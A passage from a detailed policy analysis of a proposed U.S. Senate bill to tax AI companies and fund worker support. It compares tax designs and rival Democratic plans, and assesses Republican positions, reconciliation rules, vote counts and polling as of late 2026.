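A tax on employers that replace workers with AI would be the most directly connected to job losses. Wamhoff and colleagues think some cases would be simple, such as a warehouse that installs robots and eliminates hundreds of jobs, but most would be harder. A law firm might hire fewer new lawyers without dismissing anyone, and a company that cuts staff might be reacting to a recession or sending work abroad. A new company that used machines from the start would have no employees to replace, giving it an advantage over an older competitor that had to pay the tax.

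The evidence on young workers suggests that AI's clearest effect so far is weaker hiring, which a tax on layoffs would miss. Kelly's taxes are less closely tied to displacement, but the government could collect them without having to establish why a particular employer didn't hire a particular graduate.

A tax on AI companies' revenue might be a better substitute for the usage tax. Dario Amodei's suggestion of 3 percent of the revenue from model use, which Fortune reported, would be proportional to the price customers pay. If a law firm paid $2 for the memo and someone else paid $1 for the video, the tax would be 6 cents on the memo and 3 cents on the video. It would also apply to unprofitable developers. OpenAI would have owed up to $300 million for the third quarter of 2026, depending on how much of its revenue came from model use. The tax wouldn't cover free services or the AI that companies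 run for themselves, and it would still be only loosely related to how many jobs a product displaced. But companies already record their revenue, and they couldn't reduce the tax by compressing files.

Congress could instead tax the computing power that developers use to train models. Gordon and Patel point out that such a tax would discourage the training that improves the models and would raise less money as training became more efficient. A developer would owe the tax before its model had earned any money or displaced any workers.

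Electricity is easier to measure. Wamhoff and colleagues say an electricity tax would encourage data centers to save energy and could help cover the costs they impose on the power grid, though lawmakers would have to decide how to treat data centers that generate their own power outside the utilities' meters. Virginia adopted such a tax in 2026 as the centerpiece of its budget compromise. In October, Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that the money was slow to arrive. The delay is a small reason for concern about a federal fund that would begin with a debt.

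An electricity tax would suit the 2025 roadmap better than it would suit the bill, because the roadmap was also meant to pay for energy and water systems. The tax has almost nothing to do with employment, since training a model to predict the weather could use as much power as training one to do bookkeeping.

Experts who otherwise disagree about AI taxes tend to prefer a neutral tax system, one that treats similar activities alike. Leddy, a Thomson Reuters tax journalist, found this a common theme when she surveyed expert analyses in August 2026. Kelly's taxes aren't neutral, since they single out one industry and one kind of advertising. But the experts mean different things by neutrality. The Tax Foundation uses it to argue against special treatment of AI, while Wamhoff and colleagues want to remove rules they think already favor machines over people.

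Wamhoff and colleagues compare two businesses. One borrows $500,000 to buy a machine and repays the loan over ten years, and the other pays an employee $50,000 a year over the same period. The first can deduct the machine's full price immediately, while the second deducts each year's wages as it pays them. At a 21 percent tax rate, each business eventually saves $105,000, but the buyer of the machine gets the full saving in the first year. With interest rates at 5 percent, receiving the money early is worth about $20,000. The buyer can usually deduct the interest on the loan as well.

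The advantage in this example comes from borrowing. A business that paid $500,000 in cash for the machine would deduct the cost when it spent the money, just as an employer does with wages. This makes their proposal to limit interest deductions more convincing than their case against immediate deductions in general.

They also want to tax investment gains more heavily, as Gordon and Patel do. One option they describe would tax very wealthy people's gains on traded shares every year, without waiting for a sale. Unlike Kelly's taxes, it would raise money when AI companies rose in value, even while the companies were losing money.

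A broad tax on investment gains would be less likely than Kelly's taxes to distort how people use AI, and it could raise much more. But it would also tax people who had made their fortunes in oil or property, so Kelly could no longer present the AI Horizon Fund as something the technology industry pays for. Romero, Goldman and several other endorsers praised that feature.

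## Cosponsors, rival Democratic plans and Republican views

Kelly's bill had no cosponsors on September 25, 2026, the day after he introduced it, according to Roll Call. It's unclear whether any senators have signed on since or whether a House member has introduced a companion bill.

Sponsors who want to show early support usually recruit cosponsors before introducing a bill. Kelly either didn't do that or found nobody willing, and the lack of cosponsors alone doesn't show which. He introduced the bill shortly before senators left to campaign for the midterm elections, so he had little time to recruit colleagues afterward.

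Low cosponsor counts are also normal for AI bills. A dozen bills in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, most of them far less ambitious than Kelly's, had between one and four cosponsors each. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill better shows how reluctant senators are to commit to big AI taxes. He introduced it on June 18, and 14 weeks later it still had no cosponsors.

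Several of the Democrats most likely to support Kelly's bill have their own plans. A senator who has spent months promoting one AI tax has a reason not to cosponsor another, even if she would vote for it.

### Five other plans

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the other sponsors are Democrats. Sanders, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia have introduced bills. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon set out his plan in a white paper, and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts described hers in a magazine article.

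| Plan | What it would tax | Who would pay | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | AI use, online advertising revenue and excess profits | Large technology companies | Training, service jobs, small businesses and unemployment benefits |
| Sanders | Company stock, once | AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | Payments to the public, housing, health care and education |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | Large AI companies and some employers | Public jobs |
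| Wyden | Data center revenue, with fewer tax breaks | Data center operators and some large customers | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI |
| Warner | No new tax, but a smaller tax break | Businesses that own AI data centers | No worker program reported |
| Warren | Data centers' energy use, along with wealth and corporate profits | AI companies, rich people and other corporations | Health care, guaranteed jobs and education |

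Under Sanders's plan, AI companies would pay their tax in shares, giving the federal government half of each company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that a public fund would hold the shares and could never sell them. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of their average market value. The site BillTrack50 lists the bill as S. 4825 and says it went to the Senate Finance Committee.

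Sanders estimated that the fund would at first pay about $1,000 a year per person, or $340 billion a year for roughly 340 million Americans. If this was 5 percent of the fund's value, the government's shares would have to be worth $6.8 trillion and the companies $13.6 trillion, even with nothing left over for housing or schools. That total would almost certainly have to include the AI businesses of companies like Alphabet and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three companies that Osmonbekov names as paying the tax.

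Raising the cash is a bigger problem. Sanders said it would come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. Because the government would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion a year for it to receive $340 billion.

Sanders's fund would also have some control over AI companies, unlike Kelly's council. It would hold voting shares, and a seven-member commission would use them "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. But shareholders rarely vote on individual products, so its main influence would probably be over who sits on each company's board.

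Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House Democrats. He introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 7, 2026, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The tax it proposes is closer to a sales tax, though news coverage often calls it a token tax. Osmonbekov reports that a company would owe either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. A company that sold $1 billion worth of tokens and had no other AI revenue would owe $30 million, because the token measure would come to only $20 million. The token measure would apply only if the tokens' value was more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if, for example, a company sold them cheaply to a business partner.

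At its starting rates, Casar's tax is for most purposes the same as the 3 percent revenue tax that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent. The 3 percent would apply to every sale of AI services, including sales to companies that never laid anyone off. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), is therefore not quite right that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs.

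To keep employers from avoiding the tax by running a freely available model on their own computers, Casar's bill would tax them directly if they used the model to cut their workforce costs. Kelly's bill, as reported, has no such rule. Applying Casar's rule would require proving why an employer had cut jobs, which is difficult.

The bills also differ in what they would do for people who lose their jobs. Kelly's would raise their unemployment benefits and help them train. Casar's would create a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that hired millions of unemployed people in the 1930s, to pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Kelly's approach would suit an accountant who can find similar work within a few months, while Casar's would be more useful if no such work existed. Kelly's paid service jobs overlap with Casar's plan,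 particularly in elder care, but are meant to lead to another career.

### The plans that focus on data centers

Warner, Wyden and Warren would tax the buildings and equipment that AI runs on. Warner's bill, introduced in July, would stop businesses from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment in a data center that uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. Data centers with a high environmental rating would keep the tax break.

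This would mostly change when companies pay taxes. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and the tax rate is 21 percent. If it deducts the full amount at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $420 million a year, for the same total. The Treasury gets an extra $1.68 billion in the first year and gives it back over the next four.

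Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose money from 2034 on. They put the ten-year total at about $30 billion, within a range of roughly $17 billion to $47 billion depending on how many data centers the bill covered. That would be just enough to repay the $30 billion that Kelly wants Congress to lend the AI Horizon Fund, leaving nothing for new programs. Although the three oppose Warner's bill and warn that it could drive investment abroad, they calculate that it would make the economy less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run.

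Wyden would end the same deduction for new data centers, along with some other tax breaks. He would also tax data center operators' total sales at a rate in the "low single digits", but hasn't yet chosen the exact figure. Lautz and colleagues object that a low rate on sales can be a very high rate on profit. At 4 percent, an operator with $100 million in sales would owe $4 million, which is 40 percent of a $10 million profit and twice a $2 million profit. Kelly's digital advertising tax has the same weakness.

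Wyden's plan may matter more to Kelly than the others do because Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. An aide told Roll Call in June that Wyden wanted to spend the money on a "wage-security program" for people who lose their jobs because of AI. This program overlaps with Kelly's unemployment benefit, and the two senators could probably combine their plans without much difficulty if they agreed on what to tax.

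Warren's goals are much broader. In a May article for *Time*, she proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. She wants the money to help pay for universal health care, a guaranteed job for every American and affordable education. Taxing AI is one part of a tax overhaul that she would presumably want even if AI fell short of expectations.

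### What Democrats have to choose

The plans would treat the same company very differently. A hypothetical AI developer might rent all its computing power, sell $10 billion of AI services a year, lose money and be worth $500 billion. Under Kelly's bill, it would owe no excess profits tax but would owe the AI usage tax on the data it handled. It would owe $300 million a year under Casar's bill and have to hand over $250 billion in stock under Sanders's. Warner's bill wouldn't charge it directly, because another business owns the data center, but that business might raise the rent.

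If the company went bankrupt after five years, Casar's tax would already have raised about $1.5 billion, while the government's shares under Sanders's plan would be worthless. If the company instead grew to be worth $5 trillion, the public's half would be worth $2.5 trillion, far more than a 3 percent sales tax could collect in many years. The return from public ownership therefore depends on the industry's success. A tax on use or sales raises less in the best case, but it raises money sooner and doesn't require choosing which companies will succeed.

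Kelly's combination of taxes falls between these two, since it would collect some money early and more if the companies succeeded, without making the government a shareholder. Ending tax breaks is the most modest choice. It needs no new kind of tax, but the extra money fades after a few years, so it is a poor way to pay for permanent programs.

Only Sanders's plan would satisfy someone who mainly wants the public to be able to stop a harmful product. Sanders told reporters in June that people need "the ability to stand up and say no". Kelly's taxes would not give them that ability, however high the rates were.

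Some of Kelly's endorsers evidently see no need to choose between his bill and Casar's. Randi Weingarten and Gene Sperling helped Casar announce his bill on a press call in August, then endorsed Kelly's seven weeks later. Weingarten's praise for "a Big Tech tax" is therefore weak evidence that she prefers Kelly's three taxes to Casar's one. Asad Ramzanali, who later surveyed 34 possible AI taxes, also praised Casar's bill when it came out.

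All five rival plans came before Kelly's bill, and Roll Call's report on the bill quotes none of their sponsors. Roll Call wrote only that Democrats "have yet to coalesce around a single plan" on AI safety or AI's economic effects. The sponsors prefer other taxes, but that doesn't establish that they oppose Kelly's.

### Kelly's presidential prospects

Roll Call called Kelly "a much-discussed 2028 presidential hopeful" and presented the bill as part of the Democrats' search for a clear position on AI for the midterms "and beyond". It didn't report that he had introduced the bill to help a campaign.

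Kelly published the roadmap a year before this plan and has since worked on less prominent AI bills, so he has shown more interest in the subject than a campaign would require. The plan would also be useful to an ambitious senator. It would give him something specific to say about jobs, and its endorsers include the kinds of union leaders and local officials a Democratic candidate would want.

Kelly's possible 2028 campaign could also make it harder to find cosponsors, because any senator considering a run would be helping a competitor by signing on to his best-known economic proposal. But Gina Raimondo endorsed the bill even though Axios had reported in April that she had not ruled out a 2028 campaign. If Kelly did run, the bill could become the basis of his platform and matter a good deal even if it never gets a vote in its present form.

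### Republicans and the White House

Roll Call's report includes no Republican comment on Kelly's bill. The closest remarks are the ones that two Republican senators made to Roll Call in June about AI taxes in general.

Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, opposed them. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said, adding that he would rather have decisions about AI made in the United States than in China. His argument would apply most directly to Kelly's AI usage tax.

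Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", which falls short of supporting a bill. He then turned to other priorities: giving working people a say in how companies adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns, and protecting them from higher electricity rates. Kelly's bill does little about any of these. Hawley added that Congress should consider "other ways" to make the companies work for the public good, which could include a tax but doesn't commit him to one.

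On September 14, ten days before Kelly introduced the bill, President Trump posted on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil or the internet, and complained that Google was planning to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. House Speaker Mike Johnson had told CNN the day before that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

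O'Sullivan reports that Kelly went further in his floor speech and accused the White House of "actively lobbying against regulation". All of these statements were about rules for AI, whereas Kelly's bill would tax companies without telling them what models they could build. Trump could in principle oppose regulation and still accept the taxes. That seems unlikely given how he talks about the industry, but he has been open to at least one plan for sharing its wealth. In June he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner".

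Trump's idea sounds more like Sanders's plan than Kelly's, but Trump was describing something the companies might agree to, while Sanders would take half their stock by law and use it to overrule them. Sanders said he hadn't discussed his bill with the White House. Still, a Democrat looking for a deal with Trump might get further by asking for shares than for a tax.

Other Republicans were more worried about AI than Trump was. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal program to test and monitor AI systems. In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas had joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch", and Jay Obernolte of California was working on a broader AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. John Kennedy of Louisiana was preparing a kill switch bill in the Senate, but senators didn't expect it or the other AI bills there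 to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. These efforts are about safety and aren't evidence that their Republican sponsors would vote for new taxes.

### The AI DATA Act and what both parties support

Republican senators Jim Banks and Todd Young of Indiana joined Kelly in 2026 to introduce a separate bill, the AI DATA Act, which would improve government statistics on how AI affects work. Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact* describes the act as building on the 2025 roadmap, as the tax bill does.

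The AI DATA Act would write several existing Labor Department surveys into law and update them to measure the effects of new technology. One counts job openings, hires and layoffs separately, so it could show a drop in hiring even when companies weren't laying anyone off. Another follows the same people for years, so it could show whether graduates who missed out on a first office job caught up later. The Census Bureau would also have to ask businesses every quarter for ten years how they use AI and how it has affected their workforce, and the government would publish a yearly report.

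Banks argued that the country needs reliable data to lead the world in AI. Young said the AI DATA Act would give workers and businesses more information. Supporting the bill did not require either of them to accept that AI will destroy many jobs or that technology companies owe anybody money. Three former heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics endorsed it: Erika McEntarfer, who also endorsed Kelly's tax bill; Erica Groshen, whom President Obama appointed; and William Beach, whom Trump appointed.

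Banks is also the lead sponsor of the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, joined by fellow Republican Jon Husted of Ohio and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper. The bill would improve job forecasts, study a program for rapid retraining and require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. American Action Forum lists spending under the bill totaling $53.5 million over about five years. Kelly wants to start the AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, about 560 times as much.

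Hawley's own jobs bill would require large employers to report AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining every quarter. Warner, who has the data center plan, cosponsors it. In the House, Republican Mike Lawler of New York has joined Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey on a tax credit for companies that teach their staff to use AI. The credit would cover 30 percent of the training cost and be capped at $2,500 per employee each year.

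The tax credit shows that some Republicans will spend public money on training, one of Kelly's main goals. They disagree with him about who should pay and who should get the money. Lawler's bill would lower taxes for employers and help people who still have jobs, while Kelly's would raise taxes on technology companies and also help people who have lost their jobs. Kelly's letter with the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick on the AFL-CIO's principles shows some agreement about workers' rights on the job, again without a new tax.

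Republicans have so far joined Democrats on bills to measure AI's effect on jobs, make employers disclose it and encourage them to train people. None of these bills would raise unemployment benefits or charge the AI industry for the cost of helping workers, which are the most expensive and distinctive parts of Kelly's bill.

Better data could eventually help Kelly. If the new surveys showed that AI was keeping large numbers of young people out of work, Banks and Young would have trouble dismissing figures from a system they helped build. The surveys could also give Congress a reliable trigger for raising taxes or benefits automatically, as Casar wants to do using the unemployment rate. But a Republican could also cite Kelly's remark about the AI DATA Act, "To get it right, we need the facts," as a reason to delay the tax bill.

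## The bill's prospects in Congress

The Make AI Work for Americans Act has almost no chance of becoming law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. It appears to have been introduced by one senator and to have gone no further. Roll Call gave no bill number or committee for it, but Senate tax bills normally go to the Finance Committee, which received Senator Sanders's bill in June.

Republicans control both houses until January, and a tax bill from a Democrat won't displace Congress's more urgent business. *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale to the weeks after the election, lists government funding, which Congress must settle by December 11, along with the annual defense bill and several expiring programs.

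Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends. Kelly's term runs until January 2029, so he can introduce the same bill or a revised one as soon as the new Congress meets. It would get a new number and start over in committee, and any cosponsors would have to sign on again. Endorsements have no formal role in the process, so Randi Weingarten and Regina Romero wouldn't need to renew theirs.

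### The votes Kelly would need

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks later, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, with ten races uncalled, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with one uncalled. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might finish with as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats.

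A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, but the Constitution requires tax bills to "originate in the House of Representatives". The Senate may amend them. Kelly could ask a House member to introduce a companion bill. Senators could also take a tax bill the House had already passed and replace its text with his. They did this in 2009 with a minor House bill on homebuyer tax credits for service members, which became the Affordable Care Act.

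Kelly might have a legal argument for starting the bill in the Senate anyway. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a law isn't a revenue bill in the constitutional sense if it creates a particular program and raises money to support it. That case concerned a small charge on convicted criminals that paid for help to crime victims, and Kelly's taxes would likewise go into a fund with set purposes. But the House interprets its rights more broadly and routinely sends back Senate bills that contain taxes, so he would gain little by making this argument.

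Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Hashim argues that Democrats should find the Republican votes they need more easily than before, because the scale of the defeat will embolden Republicans to go against President Trump. But that prediction is about AI safety legislation, and a Republican who wants the government to test dangerous models may still refuse to vote for a new tax. No Republican senator is known to support the tax in Kelly's bill.

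The table uses the seats called when WilmerHale published its count, and assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 256 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Pass the Senate through budget reconciliation | 51 | 55 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |
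| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

The last two rows show the main obstacles. Trump will be president until January 20, 2029, and he would probably veto the bill, given his hostility to burdens on the AI industry. Overriding the veto would require about a fifth of House Republicans and more than a quarter of Republican senators to vote for a tax increase written by a Democrat. Even if Democrats won all the uncalled races, they would still need about 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

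A Senate majority could also abolish the 60-vote requirement. That would be a large change and would help Kelly very little while Trump could still veto the bill.

### What could pass through budget reconciliation

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. The two houses first agree on a budget resolution, in which they direct particular committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. Those committees write the bill. Senate debate on it is limited to 20 hours, so opponents can't block a vote by talking. Unlike the resolution, the finished bill goes to the president.

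The main restriction is the Byrd rule. It allows any senator to object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. Senators can also object to a provision that would add to the deficit after the years the budget resolution covers, usually ten. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill goes ahead.

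Kelly's three taxes should survive reconciliation, because raising money is their main purpose. In 2022, Democrats used reconciliation to pass a law that created a minimum tax on large corporations' profits, an excise tax on stock buybacks, and a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas operations. The methane charge became law even though it was also meant to change companies' behavior, so the AI usage tax should survive even if opponents call it a way to slow AI down.

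The $30 billion for the AI Horizon Fund could also pass if Congress wrote it as direct spending, as it did with many programs in the 2021 pandemic relief law. The requirement to repay the money is more doubtful, though removing it would not harm the fund. Repayment would move money between Treasury accounts without changing total federal spending, so a senator could object that it had no budget effect.

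Higher unemployment benefits also have a good precedent, since the 2021 law extended a federal supplement of $300 a week. But if the bill ordered states to replace 75 percent of former pay without giving them the money, the parliamentarian might treat it as a rule for the states with only an incidental effect on the budget. She rejected a $15 minimum wage on those grounds in 2021, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. Kelly could point out that state unemployment benefits pass through a federal trust fund and already count as federal spending, but having the AI Horizon Fund pay for the increase would be safer.

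The rule on long-term deficits could force a bigger change. At modest tax rates, the higher benefit would probably cost far more than the taxes would raise. The government could borrow to cover the gap for ten years if the budget resolution allowed it, but not afterward. Kelly would have to raise the rates, cap the benefit or let it expire, perhaps after five years, while the taxes continued.

The council that would oversee the fund is the part of the bill most likely to be removed, because paying a few experts' expenses barely affects the budget and the council's purpose is to decide policy. The bill's sponsors might save the council by making grants conditional on its approval. Republicans tried something similar in 2025, when they tied a ban on state AI laws to federal broadband money. The parliamentarian accepted the link, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If the council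 were removed, unions would lose the provision that best matches their demand for a place "at the table", and the Labor Department could award the same grants without them.

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. President Clinton vetoed one from a Republican Congress in 1995, and President Obama vetoed one in January 2016 that would have repealed much of the Affordable Care Act. A divided government can use the procedure, since Clinton signed two reconciliation bills in 1997 after bargaining with congressional Republicans. Those bills cut taxes as well as spending, as Republicans wanted, but Kelly's bill contains no comparable concession to Trump.

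### Wyden, Neal and the rest of the majority

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon is in line to chair the Finance Committee, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). The chair decides which tax bills get a hearing and writes the version that members then amend. Wyden favors taxing the AI industry to help displaced workers, so he would be very sympathetic to the basic idea of Kelly's bill.

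Senator Ron Wyden was still promoting his own data center plan in October, a month after Kelly introduced his bill, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026). If the Senate Finance Committee took up an AI tax, it would most likely begin with Wyden's plan. Warner, Warren and Sanders, who have the other Senate plans, also sit on the committee, but Kelly doesn't. He would need a member to offer his ideas as amendments.

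Richard Neal of Massachusetts plans to chair the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, according to NBC10 Boston's *With Democrats retaking House and Senate, Mass. lawmakers eye leadership roles*. He held the job from 2019 until early 2023. His position on AI taxes is less clear than Wyden's. When his committee had to pay for President Biden's social program in 2021, it proposed higher rates on corporate profits and large incomes and avoided newer ideas, such as an annual tax on billionaires' unsold shares. This weakly suggests that he might find an excess profits tax easier to accept than a tax on units of 10 kilobytes.

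Neither chair has made AI taxes the top priority. *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress* (Elmer, 2026) reports that the agenda Wyden released the day after the election centers on affordability and oversight of corporations. OPB lists Medicaid and tariffs as his main priorities. An AI tax could fit under "affordability" if the money went to household budgets, but Kelly's fund would mainly help people who lose or change jobs, a narrower group.

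Several Democrats would rather cut taxes for workers. *Dems Debate Tax Reforms as They Eye an Affordability Agenda* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a plan from Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that would exempt a couple's first $75,000 of income. It would cost up to $6.4 trillion over ten years, and a higher top rate would recover only about $1.4 trillion of that. If Kelly's taxes raised $11 billion a year, they would cover about 2 percent of the remaining gap. Senator Chris Van Hollen's plan would exempt people earning under $46,000 from income tax and still raise $264 billion over a decade, because it includes a surtax on high incomes. If the party adopted either plan, it would face pressure to put any AI revenue toward that plan or existing programs rather than into a new trust fund.

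The majority is also more varied now that Democrats have won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because it won with little consensus on AI. With 55 senators, the leaders could lose four votes and still pass a reconciliation bill. In 2021 they had 50 senators and could lose none, so Joe Manchin of West Virginia could stop Biden's program alone. Kelly's bill could therefore pass if a few of the new members objected, but not if reluctance to raise taxes were widespread.

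### Public opinion

In the polls published so far, majorities of voters support the general idea of taxing AI companies, but none of the polls included a question about Kelly's bill.

The poll that most closely matches Kelly's proposed tax is Project 270's survey of registered voters in the states likely to decide the next presidential election, published in October 2026. Ramzanali reports that 64 percent supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Impact Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, helped conduct the survey. The result covers the kind of company Kelly wants to tax, but doesn't separate support for a tax on profits from support for one on advertising or AI use.

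In June, a survey for Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with the progressive Working Families Party, found that 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. Kelly would spend the revenue from his proposed taxes in much the same way, but those taxes aren't on employers.

Ramzanali cites both polls in a footnote that omits the sample sizes and interview dates and quotes only part of the second question. Sponsors on the left commissioned both polls, which doesn't make the results wrong but is a reason to want the full questionnaires. A question asked after several others about layoffs, for example, can get a more favorable answer.

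Support of this kind often falls once a campaign begins. In October 2018, about half of voters in Washington State told pollsters they backed a fee on carbon pollution. Oil companies spent around $30 million opposing it, and about 57 percent of voters rejected it. Technology companies could afford a much larger campaign, with a simple message to small businesses about the price of online advertising.

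Gallup's August 2026 survey, which Roll Call reported without a sample size or the exact question, measured worry about jobs, not views on taxes. It found that 27 percent feared for their jobs, compared with 15 percent of workers in 2021 and 22 percent in 2023, so the concern seems to be growing, though most people still don't share it. People who feel safe at work may well support the bill because their child can't find a first job, while those who are worried may prefer rules that prevent layoffs.

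The election is ambiguous evidence of how much AI changes votes. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because a loyal Democrat could call AI a major factor and still have voted the same way without it.

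The clearest results came from local ballot measures on data centers. Gage counts 40 of 41 that went against the industry. Voters were deciding about buildings near their homes, and the noise, water use and electricity bills that come with them. Kelly's bill doesn't tax any of these, so the votes are better evidence of support for taxing data centers directly, as Wyden wants to do, than for Kelly's bill.

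### Plausible routes

The whole bill could pass before 2029 only if Trump changed his mind or a great many Republicans defied him, and neither is likely. Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, expects the new balance of power to limit sweeping tax legislation and leave more room for targeted measures with bipartisan support. Kelly's bill is far from targeted, since it includes three new taxes and a permanent fund.

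Parts of the bill have a better chance of passing than the whole. Congress could include the training grants in a renewal of the main federal job training law, or in a compromise with Republicans who want tax credits for employers that train their staff. It would then have to find the money elsewhere or borrow it.

A sudden rise in unemployment could do more than lobbying to win support for the higher benefit. In March 2020, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a pandemic relief bill that used borrowed money to add $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Trump signed it. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a percentage of each person's pay, a problem Kelly's 75 percent minimum would also face.

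A flat supplement would be easier to pay but less precise. In Arizona, an extra $430 a week would bring someone who had earned $1,000 a week to exactly 75 percent of their former pay, but it would give someone who had earned $600 more than their old wage. If Congress wanted states to be able to pay benefits based on a percentage of former pay in the next recession, it could fund replacements for their computers now, which would cost little and need no new tax.

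Kelly's taxes could also become part of a larger bill to extend expiring tax breaks. Several temporary breaks from the 2025 tax law, including those for tips and overtime pay, expire at the end of 2028. Trump will want to extend them, and Democrats who want tax cuts for workers may agree but insist on replacing the lost revenue. An excess profits tax on AI companies could do that. This would put one of Kelly's ideas into law, but the money would pay for the tax breaks instead of going to his fund.

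Supporters of large bills sometimes have to settle for passing only part of them. After Manchin blocked Biden's program in 2021, Democrats passed a law in 2022 that kept its climate and drug-price provisions and a version of its corporate minimum tax. They dropped most of the help for families, which was the main reason many supporters had backed the program.

The remaining route is a platform for the 2028 presidential campaign, but Democrats are under pressure to act sooner. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that they can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails on AI. Guardrails are more likely than taxes to attract Republican votes, so Democrats could well spend 2027 on safety legislation and keep the taxes for the presidential race. Kelly could run on his bill, and any other candidate could borrow from it. If he gave up his Senate seat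 to run, he would leave in January 2029, and another senator would have to sponsor the bill just when its chances might be best.

If Democrats held the presidency and even narrow majorities in both houses in 2029, they could enact the taxes, the fund and a higher unemployment benefit through reconciliation. The council would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate.
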